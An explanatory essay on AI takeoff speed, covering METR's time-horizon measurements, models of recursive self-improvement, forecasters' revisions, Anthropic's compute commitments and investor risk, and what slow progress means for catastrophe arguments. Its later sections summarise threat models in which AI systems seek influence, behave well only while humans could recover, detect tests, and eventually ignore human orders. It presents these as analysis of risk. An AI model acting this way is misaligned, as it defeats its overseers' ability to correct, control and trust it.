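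### Longer tasks, weaker judgement

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) updates METR's best-known measurement, the "time horizon". METR gives AI models a large set of tasks that people have also done and rates each task's difficulty by how long people took. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can be expected to complete about half the time. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

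Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the original plot showed the time horizon doubling every four months, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. That rate is fast enough to turn a one-hour horizon into an eight-hour one within a year. But a constant doubling time is also consistent with steady progress, whereas runaway self-improvement would make the doubling time shrink.

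The models did much worse when a task required judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to choosing a research direction than to programming or mathematics, because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

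This result matters for how far the self-improvement loop can go. AI that writes code quickly lets researchers run more experiments, but they still have to decide which ones to run. If AI doesn't learn to make those decisions, people will limit the pace of research however fast coding becomes. METR's tests of released models don't show that this weakness will last, and laboratories have good reason to work on it.

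### The case that the loop is too weak

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest test of whether AI progress would keep accelerating if a laboratory stopped adding people and chips. Two of its nine authors are METR researchers. In the paper's model, better algorithms lead to more capable models, which lead to better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can weaken the whole loop.

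They calculated that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Using engineers' reported gains since coding agents appeared, they estimated that each point had added about 9 per cent. The gain per point was therefore about three-fifths of what was required in September, but it had been increasing.

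The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Reported gains may be too high, for the reasons METR gives, and a shortage of chips or data could weaken the loop further. But a gain that is still growing could pass 15 per cent without any breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The futurist Ramez Naam, citing the same model later that month, was much more sceptical. He estimated that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that ideas are getting harder to find, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that laboratories may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

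The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise find that each unit of progress is taking more effort. As with Thorstad's similar objection, the importance of this finding depends on whether better AI increases research effort faster than the effort needed for the next improvement grows.

Naam also cites OpenAI's data on research tasks, some of which AI still can't do, as evidence that the loop is weak. As with Anthropic's figures, the importance of the remaining tasks matters more than their number.

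METR's November assessment weakens another of Naam's arguments, that there were no signs of acceleration. He was writing in September about public evidence, and the best evidence for a lasting speed-up came from models that outsiders couldn't see. He had acknowledged that he could be wrong and that better data were needed.

A sceptic can accept the speed-up. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (March 2026) argued that self-improvement was real but would not lead to a fast takeoff. He expected AI tools to bring a year or more of rapid progress, which is compatible with METR's result.

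### Forecasters who expected too little

Patel changed his mind in the opposite direction. For a year and a half, he had been one of the main people arguing that AI was less useful at work because it couldn't learn as people do. In November he forecast superintelligence by 2030, largely because AI had become good at mathematics so suddenly. He thinks AI could improve just as suddenly at AI research, with models matching the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

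Benjamin Todd, a writer who tracks AI forecasts, measures that surprise in his October tally, *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd was more bullish than most forecasters and had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September.

Progress in mathematics is a good guide to progress in the parts of AI research that a computer can check. One such part is making training code run faster, where the speedup rose from 3 times to 52 times in eleven months, which looks much like what happened in mathematics. Mathematics is a poorer guide to choosing what to study, where METR's staff found nothing useful in the models' test designs. Patel's argument therefore supports rapid automation of much of AI research more strongly than automation of all of it.

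Specialists had also underestimated AI's effect on research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that METR's figures imply AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. They belong to the AI Futures Project, known for its rapid-takeoff scenario *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4 per cent. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a pace of 1.15 to 1.3 times the historical rate for the year.

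In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee abandoned a forecast that AI agents would still fail about half the time at 24-hour tasks at the end of 2026. By February, Claude Opus 4.6 had solved, in at least some of its attempts, 14 of 19 software tasks estimated to take people more than eight hours.

Lifland and colleagues now all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Several methods give similar dates. Extending Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending employees' reports of their own speed gives mid-2028. Their full model gives February 2027 if they keep only the simulations that match METR's estimate, and a later date if those simulations must also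 match a slower pace in May.

These methods are less independent than they look. Most of them use data from Anthropic, and the forecasters say that METR's assessment influenced them more than anything else. If METR's estimate is too high, most of the forecasts will be too early as well.

Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress, which is a reason to raise their forecasts but doesn't show by how much. They were mostly wrong about benchmarks and other near-term results. People who predicted an intelligence explosion have tended to set their dates too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and Sutskever thought in 2017 that AI would have solved robotics by 2020.

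### One jump or a runaway loop

A doubled pace could be the start of an explosion or a single gain that will fade, depending partly on the returns to research, r. The simplest growth model assumes that AI does all the research, so software that is 1 per cent better adds 1 per cent to research effort. While people still do much of the work, the same improvement adds only x per cent, where x is less than 1. With a fixed number of people and chips, progress then accelerates only if r multiplied by x is more than 1.

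If r times x is one-half, each gain in the pace produces a further gain half as large. The gains add up to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, so the pace doubles and then levels off.

The table shows what would happen next in five cases that all start at twice the old pace. It assumes that r is 1.25, close to the estimates from computer vision, and that the laboratory's other research inputs grow 2.4-fold a year, as laboratory staff did in Tadepalli's data. For simplicity, it treats METR's doubling as a doubling in software progress alone.

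| Effort added by 1% better software (x) | r × x | Pace after six months | Pace after a year | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, after a one-off gain | 0 | 1.5 | 1.3 | Back to 1 |
| 0.4% | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.6% | 0.75 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 0.8% | 1 | 3.1 | 4.8 | Rises while other inputs grow |
| 1% | 1.25 | 4.3 | 16 | Runs away |

The one-off gain fades because the laboratory uses up easy ideas twice as fast while its research effort grows no faster than before. The last row excludes the months needed to train each model, and that training time would keep the pace well below 16.

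Before METR's assessment appeared, two writers suggested one-off causes for the faster growth in task length. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expected growth to slow once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that Mythos might have been trained with unusually large amounts of compute, so that later models would fall back towards the trend. METR's finding about training compute is evidence against unusually large compute as the explanation for the whole year's growth. It doesn't rule out the reinforcement learning explanation, because a new training method can speed up progress temporarily without faster growth in total compute.

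The same arithmetic helps to compare the sceptical estimates with METR's. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop has three-fifths of the required strength, which would eventually make software improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra thinks a doubling of overall progress requires about that much, so the two results are compatible. Naam estimates that the loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the required strength, which would eventually raise the pace to just 1.1 to 1.25 times its old level. If AI really has raised the pace to 1.7 times its old level, either the loop is stronger than Naam thought or much of the rise is temporary.

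The most useful observation would be the same measurement a year later, again including unreleased models. A pace of about 1.3 in October 2027 would suggest that the gain was mostly a one-off. A pace still near 2 would suggest a lasting loop that is too weak to run away. If the pace had reached 5 or more without faster growth in staff or chips, a runaway loop would become the more likely explanation. A pace near 3 would be hard to interpret, because a loop that levels off at 4 also accelerates for a while, as a runaway loop does. Six months would probably be too soon to repeat the measurement, since most possible results would fall within METR's current interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

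Benchmarks may stop being useful before the comparison can be made, because Anthropic's are increasingly saturated. Cunningham and colleagues list other figures that laboratories could publish, including how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them.

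## What slow takeoff would mean for investors and laboratories

AI companies could become very profitable in a slow takeoff, but any one of them would be much less likely to become unbeatable. The outlook for investors depends on what "slow" means. AI might keep improving steadily without its gains compounding into runaway growth. Naam expects roughly this, estimating that the self-improvement loop has only a tenth to a fifth of the strength a runaway would need. Or progress might stall, leaving the models of 2028 hardly better than those of 2026. METR's measurements show no sign of a stall, but a company that signs contracts running into the 2040s has to allow for one.

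| Booster's claim | If AI improves steadily | If progress stalls |
|---|---|---|
| AI will far exceed human experts within a few years | Probably fails, though it may come true later | Fails |
| The leader will pull away for good | Probably fails | Fails |
| The economy will soon grow several times as fast | Probably fails | Fails |
| AI companies will earn very large profits | Possible, if customers keep buying and prices hold up | Unlikely, because rivals will sell equally good models |
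| AI will bring large benefits to its users | Holds | Holds for work that today's models can do |

A stall might raise the laboratories' profits at first. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about four times as much on computing for research as on answering customers' requests in the first half of 2026. If research stopped producing better models, the company could cut much of this spending and report higher profits. But competitors would soon match its models, and customers would then choose mostly on price.

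### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's accounts are the best test of how much growth AI spending requires. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of about $68 billion. That was 12 times as much as a year earlier, but quarterly growth had slowed from 144 to 47 per cent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly because it had rented $5 billion of computing power at short notice and high prices.

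In the same filing, Anthropic disclosed $895.4 billion of future spending commitments, nearly all for computing. Eight days later it raised the figure to $900.9 billion. The schedule is uneven, but spread equally over ten years, the total would be about $90 billion a year. The table uses the dates in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

| Period | Commitments | Average per year |
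|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7 billion | $71 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9 billion | $117 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | About $449 billion | $30 billion |

The largest payments start in late 2027 and average about 1.7 times Anthropic's current annual revenue. The lower figure after 2030 covers only the contracts Anthropic has signed so far, and the company will presumably need newer chips by then.

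By June, Anthropic's customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion of future purchases, roughly an eightieth of what Anthropic has committed to spend. Many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice.

### How fast sales must grow

The next table compares the $451.6 billion that falls before the end of 2030 with what Anthropic's revenue would be over the same period if it grew at a constant rate from its third-quarter level.

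| Yearly growth | Revenue, October 2026 to December 2030 | Commitments as a share of revenue | Annual rate of revenue at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $288 billion | 157% | $68 billion |
| 20% | $445 billion | 101% | $147 billion |
| 30% | $547 billion | 82% | $207 billion |
| 50% | $810 billion | 56% | $380 billion |
| 100% | $1,921 billion | 24% | $1,290 billion |

If revenue grew by about 21 per cent a year, it would just equal the commitments, leaving nothing for salaries or other expenses. Anthropic says it currently earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing. To earn two dollars for every dollar of these commitments, it would have to increase revenue by about 56 per cent a year, to about $450 billion a year by the end of 2030. That is more than Apple sold in its 2025 financial year.

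Few companies have ever grown so much, but such growth doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's revenue rose by almost as large a percentage in the third quarter alone. Growth within that quarter was slower, and Blodget (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s growth just flattened (really)* that sales had barely risen between July and September. The Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻 put monthly growth at between 3.4 and 6.6 per cent, which compounds to between 49 and 115 per cent a year. If these rough estimates are right and growth slows no further, the rate that disappointed investors is close to what the commitments require. However, Anthropic expects its growth rate to decline.

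The calculation leaves out the $146.6 billion that Anthropic had in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. It also leaves out the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in November, which raised about $93.5 billion before fees, according to Anthropic (2026). Together these come to about $240 billion, more than half of the company's commitments through 2030. With this money, Anthropic could meet those commitments even if its revenue did not grow, and would still have about $18 billion a year for everything else. But it would reach 2031 with little money left, and it would have to repay any credit it had used.

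Some of the contracts might also end early or never take effect. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) explains that $213.8 billion of the original total came with termination rights or conditions, such as the supplier securing financing, a site and official approval. Only $4.3 billion of that falls in the first year. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) reports that either side can end a separate deal with SpaceX, worth nearly $45 billion over three years, with 90 days' notice.

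Other omissions make the position worse. Anthropic expects to pay a further $150 billion to $175 billion under contracts that don't fix a sum, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). It may need still more computing power to keep up with competitors, and some of its revenue goes to the cloud companies that resell its models.

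Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of the growth it thinks possible. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it could be unable to pay. So far it has bought too little, and it had to rent expensive extra capacity in the third quarter. Anthropic has told investors that AI may soon speed up its research dramatically, but it could meet its commitments without that speedup if sales keep growing.

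### Why the leader might not pull away

A short lead is worth much less if progress never speeds up. At a steady pace, a laboratory with a three-month lead stays three months of progress ahead, and if progress at the frontier stopped, its rivals would catch up about three months later.

The best proprietary models are currently roughly three months ahead of the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long ago the best proprietary models had reached the same score as each open-weight model. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

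The gap varies with the kind of work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months for the length of task that models can complete. In cybersecurity it is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. These comparisons cover only released models, so they understate the lead of any laboratory that delays releasing its best models.

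It is also unclear whether the gap is closing. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models double about every four months, as METR's measurements of recent models suggest, the gap will hardly shrink.

An earlier forecast of this kind has failed. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) extended the trend on one index and projected that open models would catch up on that date. Dborin was half joking, and noted that the average gap across 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka still found a gap of 93 days.

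Even a constant gap would limit what the leader can charge, because customers can wait a few months and pay much less. In September, Mozilla found that the best open model scored three points below the closed leader at 60 per cent of the price. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged that two Chinese open models could do many of the programming tasks that had made Anthropic's fortune. They warn that interchangeable models would be "disastrous for frontier lab margins".

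Prices are already falling. Anthropic's revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but would have risen by about $6 billion without price cuts and discounts.

When AI prices fall, customers gain what the laboratories lose. Suppose a law firm triples its use of AI while the price falls by two-thirds. The laboratory's revenue from the firm stays the same, though its running costs probably rise, and the firm gets three times as much work for its money. A booster could therefore be right that AI would bring great benefits and still lose money on shares in the laboratory.

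The leading laboratory would still have some protection. Customers may pay a lot for a model that is three months ahead if it makes fewer mistakes in expensive work, and switching suppliers takes effort. Like any successful company, though, the laboratory would have to keep working to maintain these advantages.

### Who would lose money

Shareholders would suffer first from slower growth, because lenders and suppliers have to be paid before them. The offering price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*), about 22 times annual sales at the third-quarter rate. If investors valued the company at five times sales by the end of 2030, like an ordinary software business, sales would have to grow by about 42 per cent a year to keep it worth $1.5 trillion. If sales grew by 20 per cent a year, it would be worth about half as much.

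PitchBook (2026) calculated that even the earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. To reach that range, revenue would have to grow roughly 52 to 63 per cent a year from its third-quarter level. Justifying the share price therefore requires at least as much growth as meeting the spending commitments does, so shareholders could lose heavily even if Anthropic paid all its bills.

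Cloud companies look safer because Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, adds that Anthropic pays only as they deliver that capacity, so they have to build it first. If Anthropic got into serious trouble, the cloud companies might have to accept less than they were promised, and Google and Amazon would also lose money on their investments in it.

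Smaller companies that rent out computing power are in a weaker position. Blodget notes that firms such as CoreWeave have borrowed tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that demand will keep growing extremely fast. Their interest payments don't fall when customers need fewer chips. The Chinese business news service Yicai reported that on 14 October, the day Anthropic told investors its third-quarter revenue, CoreWeave's shares fell by 15 per cent, Nebius's by 10 per cent and Oracle's by 9 per cent. Higher than expected American inflation also contributed to these falls.

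The chips securing lenders' loans lose value when demand falls, which is also when borrowers are most likely to default. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported plan to raise $36 billion of debt to buy chips and lease them to Anthropic, with support from the chip designer Broadcom. Augment had no confirmation that the deal had closed.

Chip makers keep the money for chips they have already sold, so they would mainly lose future orders in a slowdown. If they guarantee their customers' debts, as Broadcom's support for the lease would partly do, they would lose new sales and also have to cover debts from earlier ones.

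Laboratories could also suffer if lenders pull back. Some of Anthropic's suppliers need outside finance to buy chips and build data centres, and without it they may deliver late or not at all. Anthropic would avoid some of its bills but might lack the computing power to serve its customers or train its next model.

### Could ordinary customers repay the spending?

The case for optimism is that businesses already pay for AI because it does useful work. In the year to the end of September, more than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000, and about 250 of them brought more than $10 million each, Rijo reports. About four-fifths of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage-based fees. A model only has to save these customers more than it costs them, which doesn't require superintelligence.

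A rough calculation shows what repayment would require. Suppose that 100 million office workers use AI in 2030, that Anthropic sells $450 billion of it, and that its competitors together sell the same amount. Employers would be paying $9,000 per worker. If a worker costs $90,000 a year, AI would have to make that person at least 10 per cent more productive to be worth the price. That is a large gain across so many jobs within four years, but far short of an intelligence explosion.

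Cowen's forecast makes the target look harder to reach. He expects AI to add half a percentage point to yearly growth, which over four years would make the American economy about 2 per cent larger. In an economy of roughly $32 trillion, that is about $640 billion a year, less than the $900 billion that Anthropic and its competitors would charge in this example. The two figures are compatible, because the laboratories also sell abroad and companies can pay for AI with money they used to spend on wages or other software. But if Cowen is right, much of AI companies' revenue will have to come at the expense of other businesses and workers.

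The latest spending data are mixed. SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) uses transactions from more than 85,000 American businesses that use the payments company Ramp. AI spending among the heaviest spenders peaked in July. 华尔街见闻 reports that use was still growing quickly in Ramp's data, but spending was flat at best because prices had fallen.

That pattern is good evidence that businesses find AI useful, but weaker evidence that their spending will repay the investment. Cheaper AI may eventually attract so many new uses that total spending rises again. The laboratories will benefit only if use grows faster than prices fall and customers don't take the new work to cheaper open models. One quarter of data from one payments company can't show whether that will happen.

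### Boosters who expect to wait

Some boosters never counted on a fast takeoff. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that set out to automate all work, and is now a researcher at Google DeepMind. His median date for full automation is 2040, according to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026).

Erdil doubts that software progress could keep accelerating for long on a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. He gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance in the next three years, because he thinks the evidence doesn't justify more. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, puts the chance above 50 per cent and thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

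Erdil expects a slow takeoff, but he also expects that by next year AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, a large online video game store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Someone can therefore expect AI to transform the economy and still think the leading laboratory will have capable competitors for many years.

Half of Anthropic's commitments fall before the end of 2030, nine years or more before Erdil's median date for full automation. If his forecast is right, the company will have to pay them with revenue from AI that does only parts of many jobs. But Erdil also sees a real chance of a much faster takeoff, so an investor who agrees with him can't treat slow progress as certain.

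## What slow takeoff would mean for the case for catastrophe

A slow takeoff would remove most of the suddenness from the catastrophists' argument but leave most of their reasons for expecting AI to go wrong. The table sorts their main claims by two kinds of slow progress, one in which AI keeps improving steadily and one in which it stalls at roughly its 2026 level.

| Catastrophist's claim | If AI improves steadily | If progress stalls |
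|---|---|---|
| One project will suddenly gain an unbeatable lead | Probably fails | Fails |
| Alignment has to work the first time | Weaker, because engineers can learn from similar systems | Fails |
| There will be no warning | Probably fails, though people may ignore the warnings | Fails |
| AI may pursue goals that nobody intended | Holds | Holds, but today's models are probably too weak to take over |
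| People will use AI to do great harm | Holds, and more people will have the means | Holds for what today's models can do |
| AI will concentrate power | Holds, but over many years | Weaker, because rivals will have equally good models |

Catastrophists can make their case without the claims about speed. MIRI bases its case on five points: AI won't stop at human level, superintelligence will very likely pursue goals, those goals will very likely be wrong, building such a system would be lethally dangerous, and an aggressive enough policy could prevent it. MIRI expects human-level AI to lead quickly to superintelligence and, like Hastings-Woodhouse, cites Go. But if that step took 20 years, the other points would still hold.

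More time also weakens MIRI's argument. MIRI expects extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding". The longer superintelligence takes, the more likely researchers are to understand alignment better by then.

### Failure by degrees

*What failure looks like* (Paul Christiano, 2019) describes in two parts how AI could end in disaster without a sudden takeover.

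The first part is about goals that are easy to measure. A campaign can try thousands of messages to find out what persuades people to vote for its candidate, but trial and error is much less help to a voter deciding whether the candidate deserves to win. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't throughout society. In his scenario, companies raise their profits by manipulating customers, and police forces make people feel safe by hiding their own failures. People get richer for a while, so even experts disagree about whether anything is wrong. A country that tries to slow these changes falls behind economically and militarily.

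In the second part, some AI systems seek influence for its own sake. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that wants influence has good reason to perform well. These systems behave well as long as people could recover from their failure. Then a war or a serious cyberattack sets off a chain of failures in automated systems, and people can no longer regain control. People might also lose control without an obvious catastrophe. Generals might give an order one day and find that their automated forces ignore it.

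Christiano thought fast progress would make all this worse, but added, "I'm scared even if we have several years." He also doubted that slow progress would guarantee a useful warning. If engineers are good at fixing small failures, people may never see a medium-sized one that frightens them into doing more.

One commenter on the post thought a sudden takeover was still plausible, for example if companies already had a huge stock of chips when somebody made the last necessary discovery. Another thought Christiano's mild wording misled people, because AI that ends up in charge must at some point be able to defeat humans by force. If that is right, the second part of the story ends much like a fast takeover and differs mainly in how long it takes to get there.

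A bigger weakness is that the first part is hard to test. Christiano says there may never be a moment when people agree that things have gone off the rails, so a rich and apparently contented society would fit both his story and one in which things go well. People have also fixed bad measures before, for instance by changing exams that schools had learned to teach to. Christiano accepts that such repairs will work for a time, but he expects them to become so complicated that people will need AI to make them, and the AI they use might seek influence too. This defeats the repairs only if the AI doing the checking fails in the same way as the AI it checks, and models that different organisations train for different purposes might not fail in the same way.

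He also thought training might settle on roughly the right goals before any system is sophisticated enough to fake them, because training changes systems a little at a time. He said he didn't know how often influence-seeking would appear.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a route to disaster that does not require any AI to seek power. They argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well because they need people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. If AI does the work, most people lose their wages, and companies have less reason to make what those people want. A government that lives on taxes from AI profits, like one that lives on oil revenue, has less reason to listen to its citizens.

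Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. Voters might try to protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from AI can spend those profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide less and less. In the worse one, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many people can't afford necessities.

Solving alignment in the usual sense wouldn't prevent this. An AI that faithfully does what its company wants can still help the company replace its staff and lobby against a tax. Kulveit and colleagues say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

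Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but omit feedback that would slow the decline. People who are losing their jobs and influence can organise, vote and strike, and he finds it implausible that a society would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects some of the greatest disruption to come from people's reactions to the prospect of superintelligence, possibly before it exists. He calls this a "social singularity".

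Events in the autumn of 2026 lend his view some support. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces Jacob Coxon's post announcing his resignation, which had 170 million views. Less than three weeks later, the leading companies signed the White House accord. The accord is unenforceable, but it was a fast reaction to a danger that hasn't arrived.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate the objection, arguing that competition will push aside anyone who resists because a company that keeps people in charge will lose to one that doesn't. This is convincing for companies in the same market but less so for countries, which can keep human judges or teachers for decades without being conquered. A slow takeoff would also give countries more time to decide which jobs to protect and how to share the income from the rest.

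Norway is a more hopeful example of an oil state. It was a well-established democracy before it found oil, and it stayed one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives can survive it. But Norwegians kept their jobs and their value to the state, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about a world in which people lose both.

Gradual disempowerment could happen without an intelligence explosion, but only if AI eventually does almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Someone who thinks AI will always need a lot of human help has little reason to fear gradual disempowerment.

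### Is the explosion the right question?

In November, Smith questioned whether the intelligence explosion is the right thing to discuss. His doubt makes sense if AI can become dangerous without one, because people could then be in danger even if no explosion were near.

AI's progress in mathematics shows that a single ability can improve enormously without an intelligence explosion. Smith quotes Dwarkesh Patel's comparison between 2023, when a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and 2026, when AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. METR found a doubled pace at Anthropic, which is far short of an explosion. If AI became equally good at designing viruses over another three years, the danger would be clear whether takeoff was fast or slow.

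Smith's doubt is therefore well founded in the case of misuse. Takeoff speed still affects what to do, because it determines how long governments have to respond and whether a short lead is worth racing for.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have a different reason for thinking the explosion matters less than it seems. They calculate that AI could bring more than 300 years of technological progress in a decade even without setting off a software feedback loop. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing once AI matches human researchers, but each year algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient and the computing power for running AI doubles. Total AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in ten years.

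They estimate that making a century of progress in a decade needs only about 600 times as much research effort. They raise the requirement to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, but this is still a thousandth of the research effort available in their scenario.

The result depends heavily on how useful the extra thinking is. In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse try a harsher assumption, in which more and more research has to wait for experiments and every tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to the pace. Progress is then 13 times as fast as today by the end of the decade, and they admit that "the case no longer seems clear". The pace averages about seven times today's over the ten years, which gives 70 years of progress at today's pace. If ideas also get harder to find as quickly as they estimate, this falls to about 40 years.

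Forty years of progress in ten would still strain most institutions, so MacAskill and Moorhouse's general point holds even if their figure of 300 years is wrong. But their scenario begins with AI that can do almost all the thinking in research as well as people can, and METR's tests, in which models designed useless evaluations, suggest that AI can't do this yet. MacAskill and Moorhouse show that the world could change very fast without an intelligence explosion, but their argument still requires extremely capable AI.

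### What more time buys

A slow takeoff would give engineers many more chances to test their alignment methods. If a new frontier model takes three months to train, a one-year takeoff allows about four generations of models, and a ten-year takeoff allows about 40. Each generation would also differ less from the one before. The extra tests would help less if models detect them, as Christiano says they already do. Researchers would then need the extra years to find ways to examine a model without relying on its behaviour.

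A slow takeoff would give politicians time to change their minds. California's governor vetoed one AI safety bill in 2024 and signed a milder one a year later. To illustrate decisions made without such time, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. In their version, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

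The public would also have longer to build defences. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, observes that AI that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip only a couple of years later. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and thinks society should use it to prepare, because trying to stop the spread of AI altogether won't work. Banks could repair their software, for example, and laboratories that make DNA to order could screen their customers better.

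Open-weight models trail the best proprietary ones by about three months, so defenders have only that long a buffer against attackers who can rent powerful chips. Slower progress at the frontier wouldn't necessarily lengthen the gap, but defenders would have fewer new dangers to deal with in each three-month period.

### What more time costs

In a slow takeoff, many more organisations could have dangerous AI than in a fast one, where only a few laboratories might have it before the outcome became clear. Suppose each organisation with such a system has a 1 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose. With three organisations over two years, the total risk is about 6 per cent. With 30 organisations over ten years, it is about 95 per cent. To bring the total back to 6 per cent, each organisation would have to become about 50 times safer.

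Although the numbers are invented and defences would improve over ten years, the example shows why a catastrophist shouldn't assume that slower is safer. A slow takeoff lowers the chance that one AI overpowers everyone, but it creates more opportunities for misuse and accidents.

Catastrophists would also lose credibility if their near-term forecasts failed. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, in a reply that Smith also reproduces, put the chance at more than 10 per cent within ten years.

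How much a decade without disaster should count against the catastrophists depends on how likely they said disaster was. A minister might think there is a 40 per cent chance that they understand AI correctly, and see no danger if they are wrong. If they predict a 50 per cent chance of disaster within the decade and none occurs, the minister's confidence in them should fall to 25 per cent. If they predict a 10 per cent chance, it should fall only to about 38 per cent.

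Voters are unlikely to do this arithmetic, and they may remember a 10 per cent warning as a failed prophecy. People also forget the conditions attached to forecasts. Christiano's "coin flip" assumes development at full speed, so a slowdown would leave it untested, but the public might conclude that he was wrong.

For now, catastrophists have some credibility to lose. Williams notes that in a 2022 tournament, forecasters with excellent records gave AI a 2.3 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI achieved one in July 2025. A scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has also held up surprisingly well. But successful forecasts of what AI can do are only modest evidence about whether it will turn against people.

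Eric Horvitz of Microsoft has been on both sides of the argument over how much attention long-term AI outcomes deserve. In a 2012 account quoted by Thorstad, Horvitz and the computer scientist Bart Selman described an expert panel that complained about "a tendency" to dwell on radical long-term outcomes and overlook more immediate issues. In September 2026 Horvitz co-wrote the paper that urges governments to prepare for an intelligence explosion. If takeoff is slow, the panel's complaint will sound right again, and the same governments will be less willing to listen a second time.

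### Whether to slow down anyway

An emergency pause would be harder to justify in a slow takeoff. Slow progress would already give more time to the institutions that supporters of a pause say can't keep up. A government could wait for evidence of a particular danger and then pass a law against it. A pause to solve alignment first would also last longer, and each year of it would deprive patients and workers of the benefits of better AI.

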